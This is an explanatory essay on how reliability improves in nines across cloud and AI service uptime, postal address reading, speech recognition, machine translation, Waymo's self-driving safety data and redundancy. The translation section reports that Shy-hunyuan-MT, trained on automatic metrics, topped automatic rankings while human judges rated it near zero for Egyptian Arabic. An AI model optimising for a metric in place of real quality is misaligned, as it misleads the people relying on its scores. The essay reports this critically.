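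In Treynor and colleagues' example, the service has one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of it, equivalent to 1.6 complete outages. The remaining 27 minutes therefore give engineers about 17 minutes per outage: two to detect the problem, five for an engineer to start work and ten to stop the damage. With a five-nines target and equally frequent outages, they would have less than two minutes per outage, even if every dependency also gained a nine.

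Longer chains of dependencies don't require ever more nines. If a storage system supports three services an app needs, engineers count it as one dependency, because its failure takes the app down only once. They can also make a dependency less critical, for instance by keeping a recent copy of its data to use when it fails.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, warns in *Availability with dependencies* that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude. AWS also notes that some dependencies, such as internet routing, have no known availability target.

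### How reliable are cloud services in practice?

One large failure can use up many years of error budget. In October 2025, a fault at AWS in Virginia disrupted customers for about 15 hours, as much downtime as a four-nines target allows in 17 years. Google Cloud had a large outage in June 2025, and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had one on November 18. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) reports that claude.ai had errors for about three hours that day and that Anthropic attributed them to an outside supplier.

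Donnellan and colleagues at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, report a yearly survey of whether data center operators have had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. An operator with five outages counts the same as an operator with one, so the table also includes an estimate of the average number of outages per operator, which assumes that outages occur at random.

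| Survey year | Operators with an outage | Estimated outages per operator in three years | Years per nine since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 1.35 | – |
| 2023 | 55% | 0.80 | 13 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.69 | 33 |

Progress seems to have slowed, but the survey is too small to be sure. About 780 operators answered in 2023 and 750 in 2025, so chance alone could produce a drop of nearly five percentage points between those two years. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that more complex systems and strained power grids are offsetting better design and management. About one in ten of the outages in the 2025 survey were serious or severe.

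Each data center has become more reliable, but the total number of outages has kept rising because there are more data centers, as Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) explains.

Fewer data center outages don't necessarily mean more reliable cloud services. A service that runs in several data centers can survive the loss of one, but a bad software update can break it in all of them. Operators named software and configuration errors as the most common cause of major outages at their outside IT providers. The survey figures also start in 2020, so they can't show whether cloud services are more available than they were 15 years ago.

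Availability may also improve slowly even when engineering gets better, because a team that meets its target easily can release features more often until failures use up the budget again. The number of years per nine would then measure how quickly companies raised their targets, rather than how quickly they could have improved. Dutton suggested that surgeons may similarly use safer anesthesia to attempt harder operations.

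### How often are AI services down?

The figures below come from the companies' own status pages, except the April figure for Claude's API, which other companies' programs use to reach the models. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported that figure from Anthropic's data. The last column converts each percentage to downtime over 90 days.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Nines | Downtime per 90 days |
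|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 2.0 | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 2.1 | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 2.3 | 11.7 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 1.9 | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 2.2 | 13.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025–March 2026 | 99.99% | 4.0 | 0.2 hours |
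| ChatGPT | December 2025–March 2026 | 99.91% | 3.0 | 1.9 hours |

Uptime Institute considers Claude's April availability substandard for business use. Anthropic (2026) reported slightly better availability for the API in June, and by late August it reported 43% less downtime than in April. At that pace, Claude would gain a nine, meaning a tenfold cut in downtime, about every 1.4 years, but one long outage could undo the four months of progress.

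OpenAI's services look much more reliable, but the two companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI (2026) averages across all models, customer tiers and types of error, and warns that individual customers' availability may differ. Availability of 99.99% over four months allows only 17 minutes of complete downtime, yet The Next Web (2026) counted about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in roughly nine months, or 18 a month. Both figures can be right if most incidents affected only a small part of the service.

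The figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's stop in March, so they leave out two major ChatGPT outages that The Next Web mentions, on April 20 and July 23. They also leave out a July 25 outage that affected parts of ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

Users' complaints provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' definitions. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla, which counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. An app with more users will get more complaints about the same fault, so this doesn't prove that outages became eight times as common.

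Under Google's rule, a product with a 99.9% availability target needs a model service with 99.99% availability. In the 90 days to late August, Claude's API had 54 times as much downtime as 99.99% availability allows. A company that built such a product on this API alone would have missed its target even if its own software had worked perfectly.

AI services also depend on other services. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a fault at Microsoft had disrupted Claude's access to customers' email and calendars for more than 24 hours. During a separate problem the next day, some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others did not run.

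None of these figures measures whether the models' answers were correct. Google's handbook treats the correctness of ordinary cloud services as important, but usually not as the reliability engineers' responsibility. An AI service can therefore have four nines of availability while an agent that uses it fails one task in ten.

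## How quickly did machines learn to read addresses, transcribe speech and translate?

In early 1997, sorting machines at the US Postal Service (USPS) could read about one handwritten address in eight. By 2013 they could read nearly 98%, so the share left for people fell tenfold about every ten years. Speech recognition and translation software has also improved a great deal, but it is harder to say how many nines it has gained. Researchers usually score it against answers that people wrote, and the best software now makes about as few mistakes as those people do.

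### Reading addresses

A sorting machine can read an address correctly, misread it or return no answer. The read rate is the share of mail pieces whose address the machine resolves without human help, and the error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, a plan for testing USPS equipment, treats these as the two key measures.

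The software gives each answer a confidence score, and the machine rejects any address that scores below a cutoff. Operators can raise the cutoff to misread fewer addresses, but the machine will then reject more. In this invented example, the same software handles 1,000 letters at three cutoffs.

| Confidence required | Letters read | Letters misread | Letters left for people | Nines (answers only) |
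|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 40 | 50 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 900 | 9 | 100 | 2.0 |
| High | 700 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 |

The strictest setting makes the machine's answers 1.5 nines more reliable than the loosest, but people have to read six times as many letters. This can be worthwhile because typing in an address costs little, while a misread letter goes to the wrong place. Chip makers similarly benefit from testing chips and throwing out the bad ones.

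USPS set up a human fallback before its software could read addresses well. When a machine couldn't read an address, it sent a picture to a remote encoding center, where an employee typed the address in. The first center opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and at one time 55 centers employed about 32,000 people, according to NALC, the letter carriers' union.

Sargur Srihari's group at the State University of New York at Buffalo developed the software for reading handwriting. USPS had by then spent more than ten years researching ways to sort mail more efficiently, according to *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999). *Smart decoder* (Down To Earth, 1997) reports that the program first deciphered the ZIP code, then compared the handwriting with the names of streets in that area. It could therefore choose from a short list of real streets instead of making out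 every letter.

By April 1997 the system was running at 34 sites. Down To Earth says it could read up to 20% of handwritten addresses, but a news story reposted on the SABDA website gives a figure of 10% to 14%. Associated Press employees wrote 20 test letters, and the machine sorted four correctly. It had trouble with "200 West Ave. E." and with a ZIP code that had too much space between the digits.

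Two years later, the machines could read 53% of hand-addressed mail, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). The last figure in the table comes from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013).

| Date | Handwritten addresses read | Left for people | Years per nine since previous row |
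|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | 10–14% | About 88% | – |
| July 1999 | 53% | 47% | 8 |
| February 2013 | Nearly 98% | About 2% | 10 |

The read rate rose by about 18 percentage points a year in the first period and three a year in the second, but the number of years per nine hardly changed. The starting point is uncertain. Route Fifty gives a read rate of 2% for 1997, while Tech Monitor dates the same figure to 1995, which fits better with the other reports. The uncertainty makes little difference to the pace, since people still have to read most of the addresses whether a machine reads 2% or 12% of them.

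Machines improved slightly faster at reading printed addresses. They could read 35% of them in 1995, according to Tech Monitor, and 99.5% in 2013, according to USPS, which is an average of 8.5 years per nine.

Progress seems to have slowed since then. USPS (2024) reports that machines can read about 99% of all addresses, but the 2013 rates for handwritten and printed mail already implied an overall rate between 98% and 99.5%. At a large Utah plant, people still have to look at about 2.5% of letters, or 75,000 of the 3 million that pass through each day, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*.

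USPS also has less to gain from further progress. People send far fewer handwritten letters than they used to, and since 2014 only the Salt Lake City center has remained open. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* describes one upgrade that USPS expected to raise the read rate by eight percentage points, which works out to $11.6 million a year per point. At that price, going from 90% to 99% would save $104 million a year, and going from 99% to 99.9% would save $10 million. (Part of the saving probably came from fewer misread letters, so the true value of a point may be lower.)

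All these figures are read rates, which count a misread letter as read. The error rate takes more work to measure because someone has to establish the correct address for every letter in the test. The USPS test plan called for a million images of handwritten mail from at least 120 sites, but correct answers for only a smaller sample. The 1999 USPS contract paid bonuses both for read rates above 75% and for fewer errors, since a contractor paid only for the read rate could raise it by letting the machine guess.

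### Transcribing conversations

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please send the report to Ann" and the machine writes "please send a report to Ann today," it has substituted one word and inserted another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

A low word error rate can still leave most sentences with a mistake. If 5.8% of words are wrong and the errors are independent, a 20-word sentence has a 30% chance of being transcribed correctly. Reliability is then 1.2 nines per word but less than 0.2 nines per sentence.

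A standard test of speech recognition uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. Early recognizers relied on statistical models of speech sounds that engineers had partly designed by hand. In the early 2010s, developers replaced much of this with deep neural networks, which learn the patterns from recordings. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on Switchboard and on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) gives both sets of results.

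| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The machine made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both tests. But the transcribers were doing routine work rather than their best, and they heard only short fragments from one side of each call. IBM's researchers doubted the human figures and hired their own transcribers. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet matched people on Switchboard and that doing so on CallHome was "a distant dream." Almost all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, so the machines had few examples of the way friends and relatives talk in CallHome. Expert transcribers had less trouble moving from Switchboard to CallHome.

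The choice of transcribers matters because a spontaneous conversation has no script, so researchers can only check the machine's output against another person's transcript. Microsoft's researchers cite earlier work, on a different set of calls, in which extremely careful transcribers still differed from one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. For quick transcriptions, the figure was 9.6%.

This disagreement sets a floor on the error rates that such a test can measure. If two equally careful transcribers differ on 4.3% of words and rarely make the same mistake, each is wrong on about 2%. A flawless machine scored against either transcript would then appear to make errors on 2% of words. As long as errors are rare and seldom coincide,

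measured error rate ≈ machine's error rate + reference's error rate.

| Machine's true error rate | Measured error rate | True nines | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 3% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 2% | No limit | 1.7 |

If this machine gained a true nine every five years, the measured pace would be 8 years per nine as its true error rate fell from 10% to 1%, and 32 years per nine as it fell from 1% to 0.1%. Progress would seem to have nearly stopped even though the true pace was constant. With a 2% floor, Microsoft's 5.8% error rate in 2016 left room for less than half a nine of further measurable progress on Switchboard.

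The floor on measured error rates is probably higher for difficult audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* points out that accented speech may be harder for human transcribers than ordinary conversation, so the reference transcripts are likely to contain more errors for the speech that machines also transcribe least accurately.

For a 2025 translation contest, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organizers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and transcribed them with Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer from OpenAI. Whisper sometimes invented text or left out the punctuation. Contestants then translated the clips, usually from these transcripts. For 11 languages, the best system's score averaged 83 out of 100 on speech, compared with 88 on news and 89 on social media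 posts. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that transcription errors caused much of the difference. If so, speech recognition in 2025 still made enough mistakes on everyday recordings to harm translations that relied on it, though these scores can't be converted into a word error rate.

### Why a translation score is not an error rate

For years the usual measure of machine translation was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also appear in a person's translation of the same text. A higher score means more overlap. Most sentences have many correct translations, and BLEU gives a lower score to any that differ from the person's version, so a score below the maximum doesn't necessarily mean the machine made errors.

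Data in *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) show how large this effect is. Two people translated the same English texts into German, and annotators marked the mistakes in both versions. In 73 passages, neither translator made any. Kim and colleagues scored one version of these passages against the other with chrF, a relative of BLEU that compares runs of letters, and got an average of 59.9 out of 100. A translation without errors can therefore fall about 40 points short of a perfect score.

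In another 215 passages, the scored translation was again free of errors but the reference was not, and the average chrF score fell to 52.2. Some of this drop may reflect harder passages, because a measure that ignores the reference also gave lower scores. But chrF's correlation with human judgments of quality also fell, from 0.14 to −0.16, so higher scores tended slightly to go with worse translations. Both correlations are weak and come from one language pair. Still, they suggest that once machines translate better than the people who write the references, a closer match to the reference can indicate a worse translation.

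Word overlap also misses small errors that matter a lot, such as a wrong name, which may change only one word in a paragraph. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the reference translations with other names, up to eight of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine translation systems switched order.

Newer measures use neural networks trained on human ratings, or ask a language model to act as a judge. Developers can train their systems to please these measures too. In the 2025 contest, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had used two similar measures as a training signal. For Egyptian Arabic, where it also ranked first, human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100. (Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which automatic measures tend to miss.)

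### Counting translation errors

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest in which annotators highlight each mistake in a translation and mark it as minor or major. In 2025, across 14 language pairs, they found an average of 2.6 errors per passage of about 100 words, including 1.0 major error. These averages include weak systems as well as strong ones.

Even these counts are hard to compare between languages. Annotators marked 1.4 errors per passage in Maasai, an East African language, and 3.6 in Serbian, but the best Maasai translation scored 9.8 out of 100 and the best Serbian one scored 94.2. The Maasai count is probably low because an annotator can mark a whole ruined passage as a single error.

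Comparisons between years are no better. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 561,481 errors in 102,060 annotated items from the 2026 contest. That is 5.5 errors per item, 2.7 of them major, or more than twice as many as in 2025. The languages, texts and systems all changed between the two years, and the items may have been longer, so the increase surely doesn't mean that machine translation became twice as bad. The organizers had also started choosing harder texts in 2025 because the systems had become so good. The contest can therefore rank systems each year, but its error counts can't show how fast they are improving.

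A more careful comparison uses the same texts and the same annotator. One researcher went through nine Serbian translations of each of 40 English documents again and calculated the share of words that fell inside a marked error. The table shows six of the nine translations.

| Translation | Words marked wrong in the official evaluation | Words marked wrong by the researcher | Nines (researcher) |
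|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 5.7% | 7.0% | 1.2 |
| Human translator | 19.2% | 7.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| UvA-MT | 76.6% | 14.7% | 0.8 |
| Claude 4 | 9.1% | 15.2% | 0.8 |

By the researcher's count, the best machine made about a quarter fewer errors than the human translator, a lead of 0.13 of a nine. But the two evaluations of the human translation differ by 0.39 of a nine, three times that lead. The evaluations differ most on UvA-MT because the official annotators marked every word as wrong when the system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, although Serbian speakers read both.

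Other studies confirm how much annotators disagree. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had ten people rate the same 651 translations out of 100. The ratings of a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that people agree more often about major errors than minor ones, so counts of major errors are probably more trustworthy than counts of minor errors.

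Tencent's work also provides one of the few measurements of progress against a fixed standard. In a sample of 5,000 real texts, 56% of the translations by its previous model, Hy-MT2, had at least one accuracy problem. Hy-MT3 cut the share of translations with mistranslations by 43%, or 0.24 of a nine, and the share with omissions or additions by 74%, or 0.59 of a nine. Both models date from 2026, so reliability improved by at least one nine about every four years for mistranslations and about every two years for omissions and additions.

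The true pace may be slower than this. Language models counted the errors using a scoring method that Tencent developed partly to guide its own translation work, so Hy-MT3 could have improved more on the test than in reality, as Shy-hunyuan-MT did. The estimate also relies on a single step between two models.

Comparing machines with human translators avoids some of these problems, because both translate the same texts in the same year. In the WMT evaluations of 2022 and 2023 that Kim and colleagues examined, a human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first for none of three. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the passages in the human translations contained at least one marked error.

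Human translators still beat machines in some languages, although Kim and colleagues conclude that human reference translations are no longer the best available. In the larger 2025 contest, humans beat every machine in five of 15 language pairs and shared first place in a sixth. The five included Icelandic, Estonian and translation from English into Japanese. The contest's translators are professionals, but they don't necessarily check their work as thoroughly as someone translating a novel or a court document.

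In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim and colleagues used a language model to rank the 2026 entries and found a similar pattern. Machine drafts corrected by people came first on average, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. Corrected drafts may be more polished, or the model may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as machine drafts tend to do.

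### Training data and new methods

Much of the progress in speech and translation came from training on more examples. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how errors fell as they trained neural networks on more data for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the error followed a power law,

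error = an⁻ᵇ,

where n is the amount of training data. This has the same form as Duane's law, with examples in place of hours of running time. A later paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), lists several other studies that found the same relationship.

Each nine again takes 10^(1/b) times as much as the one before, and halving the errors takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

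| b | Data needed to halve errors | Data needed for one nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.3 | 10 times as much | 2,154 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

Hestness and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that predicts a b of 0.5. The lower values in the table show how quickly the amount of text needed rises if learning is slower. If b were 0.1, no realistic amount of new text would add another nine.

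The power law also eventually breaks down for any one model. Hestness and colleagues found that a model of fixed size improves more slowly once it lacks the capacity to use the extra data, so they had to enlarge the model to keep the error falling. Their formula for a single model therefore includes a constant, which acts as another floor on the error. Mistakes in the reference answers would raise the measured floor even for a model without this limit.

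New methods can reduce errors without more data. A method that halves a, the constant at the front of the formula, halves the errors at every amount of data. Achieving the same reduction by adding data alone would take four times as much data when b is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much when b is 0.1. Better methods therefore matter more when adding examples brings little improvement, which helps explain why these fields moved forward in jumps.

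Speech recognition improved sharply when developers began using neural networks to model sounds. IBM's researchers then reported substantial gains from adding neural networks that predict the next word or letter from those before it. Translation systems went from statistical tables of matching phrases to neural networks trained only to translate, and then to general language models, which most teams in the 2025 contest used. Address reading made a large early gain when Srihari's group began matching handwriting against lists of real streets.

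A method can improve results even without additional training examples. Tencent's researchers tested several models on the 2026 contest texts, first asking for an immediate translation and then letting the model reason before it answered. With reasoning, the score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, rose from 83.7 to 92.6 points out of 100, which cut its distance from a perfect score by more than half. However, the model was judging its own translations. When the other judge, a model from OpenAI, scored them, the score rose from 79.2 to 83.5, which cut the distance by about a fifth.

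## How quickly are self-driving cars improving?

Between 2015 and 2020, the rate at which test drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars fell by one nine (a tenfold cut) about every 3.6 years. Waymo, a Google subsidiary, now carries passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas, and its cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That difference has hardly changed since 2023, even though the cars' total driverless mileage has grown 38-fold.

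### From a demonstration to 4,000 cars

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) says the company completed the first truly self-driving ride on public roads at the end of 2015. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

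Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown tenfold about every 1.4 years, from the first million miles it announced in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023) to 271.3 million by June 2026, according to its safety page. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

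### How often test drivers took over

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, which is any time the test driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The first four rows of the table come from the 2017 post and a later Waymo post (2019). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the figures for 2019 and 2020, and TechYes gives the rate for 2021. The last two rows come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group.

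| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Years per nine since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 1.6 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 26 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 13 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.8 |
| 2021 | 7,900 | Got worse |
| 2023 | 17,311 | 5.9 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 44 |

Disengagements became 24 times rarer from 2015 to 2020, a gain of 1.4 nines. Because there were only 21 disengagements in 2020, random variation alone means the true pace could be anywhere from about three to four years per nine.

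Waymo's engineers recreated each disengagement in simulation hundreds or thousands of times, changing the positions and speeds of the other road users, and checked that a fix worked in all the variations. In 2016 the company drove more than a billion simulated miles, compared with 636,000 real miles in California.

The rate then got almost four times worse in one year. Waymo blamed a new vehicle it had begun testing. This shows the measure's main weakness, which is that companies had to report only their test driving. Miles driven under a commercial permit did not count, according to the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2026). As Waymo moved its mature cars into commercial service, the reports increasingly covered the technology it was still developing.

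Each company also decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. If a driver took over and a simulation later showed that the car would have coped, some companies reported the event and others didn't. In 2023, Amazon's Zoox reported ten times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, but it had only four disengagements and a smaller, less varied service area. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, reported no disengagements in about 580,000 miles with test drivers. That October, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her 20 feet, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

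California has now abolished its disengagement reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

### Two or three nines in five years?

Karpathy's recollection of his time at Tesla implies 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Waymo took 3.6 years per nine in its best period. Cruise was closer to Karpathy's figure. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Cruise's disengagements fell from over 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. That is at least 2.2 nines in 15 months, though Cruise drove less than five miles in the first of those months. By 2020 it was down to one disengagement per 28,520 miles, a further 1.9 nines in a little under four years, or about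 two years per nine. But Cruise's later report of zero disengagements makes its record hard to trust.

Karpathy's figure is plausible but on the fast side. It also applies to an early stage, when drivers were still in the cars. If a typical trip is five miles, Waymo's test cars improved from 2.4 nines per trip in 2015 to 3.8 in 2020.

Tesla's progress is much harder to check. Crowe notes that California did not require reports on systems below Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, and Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" was at Level 2, which means a person must supervise it all the time. Any crash rate for such a system measures the driver and the software together. No national rule requires companies to publish the miles they drive, and Tesla crash rates that can be compared with Waymo's are hard to find.

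### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements because companies must report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The table covers all 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and includes crashes that were other people's fault.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Waymo's lead in nines |
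|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% | 1.3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% | 0.7 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% | 0.7 |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts (about 3, 80 and 183) but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build that benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in each county. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

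There are several other reasons to be careful with these figures. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving because nobody is inside to be hurt. Empty cars probably aren't the main reason for Waymo's lead, since crashes that set off an airbag are down by the same 82%.

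Waymo did this analysis itself, though its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which puts Waymo half a nine ahead. The two analyses may differ because they count different kinds of crash.

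The crash data don't show much further progress. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles, to October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. The reduction was 82% after about 170 million miles and is still 82% now. Under Duane's law, a 38-fold increase in total miles would typically cut the failure rate by a factor of three to nine. The 2023 rate rests on only about three crashes, but even allowing for that, Waymo's injury rate is unlikely to have fallen more than 2.5-fold relative to human drivers.

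There is little sign that Waymo's running totals are hiding recent improvement. Subtracting the totals for March 2026 from those for June leaves about 27 injury crashes in 51 million miles, a rate 83% below the benchmark.

One likely reason is other drivers. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes and are only 48% rarer than for human drivers, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% rarer. Waymo doesn't say how often its car was in front, but a car can do only so much to avoid being hit from behind. If Waymo eliminated every other injury crash but rear-end collisions stayed as common as they are now, it would gain only 0.3 of a nine.

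### Have the cars driven far enough?

Consumer Watchdog quotes a 2016 estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety.

The lower figure follows from the 3/n rule. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe. Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, so it probably passed 300 million in August.

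But that distance is enough only if none of the crashes was fatal, and Waymo's safety page doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two would raise it to 630 million. The miles also come from several vehicle models and many software versions, so they are evidence about the average safety of past cars rather than the safety of the current one.

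Detecting smaller differences takes billions of miles. A fleet with a fatal crash rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it was safer. That would take Waymo about 25 years at its current pace, or about five years with 20,000 cars.

Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo long ago drove the miles needed to determine whether it has fewer of them than human drivers. Humans have 3.77 per million miles, and under the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate would take less than a million miles without an injury.

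### An easier task

Some of Waymo's reliability comes from narrowing what the cars have to do. For example, a car that can't determine which lane to take can stop and request help from a remote employee, who picks the lane or draws a path. The employee doesn't drive the car, which still has to avoid collisions by itself. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them," but he says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

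Asking for help can add nines in the same way as a mail-sorting machine that rejects addresses it can't read:

failure rate = rate of situations the car can't handle × share it doesn't recognize in time.

Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, but recognizes 99.9% of these situations and stops safely. It then fails once per million miles, and three of its six nines of reliability per mile come from stopping safely. Figures for how often Waymo's cars ask for help are hard to find, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many nines they gain this way. Even a safe stop delays the passenger and may block the road.

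Waymo also chooses where to drive. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's September 2026 estimates of the size of Waymo's service areas. The 12 areas with estimates total about 3,900 square kilometers, or 0.04% of U.S. land.

Even human drivers' crash rates vary widely by city. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, a gap of half a nine. Waymo's own rates vary much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. As a result, Waymo is a full nine safer than human drivers in San Francisco but less than half a nine safer in Los Angeles.

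As its software improves, Waymo can either reduce crashes in the places it already serves or expand to places where driving is harder. It has expanded quickly since 2023. In September 2026 it began public service in Denver, which gets a lot of snow, unlike the five cities in its crash data.

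## Is it cheaper to add redundancy or to build better components?

Redundancy means using spare or duplicate parts so that a system keeps working when one part fails. It can be a cheap way to add nines if the parts are already good and fail for unrelated reasons. A majority vote among three such parts raises reliability from two nines (99%) to 3.5. But if 5% of failures hit every copy at once, no number of copies can raise two nines above 3.3. Language models share many of their mistakes, so a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model.

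### Three copies and a vote

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. His basic method was to run three copies of the machine and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three fail is p³. The vote goes wrong in either case, so

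failure rate = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

| One copy fails | The vote fails | Nines before | Nines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.030% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.00030% | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Tripling a part costs about the same in every row, but it adds 0.6 of a nine to a poor part and 2.5 nines to a very good one. When failures are rare, the voted system has twice as many nines as the part, minus about half a nine, so each nine added to the part adds two to the system. If each copy fails more than half the time, voting makes the system less reliable than a single copy.

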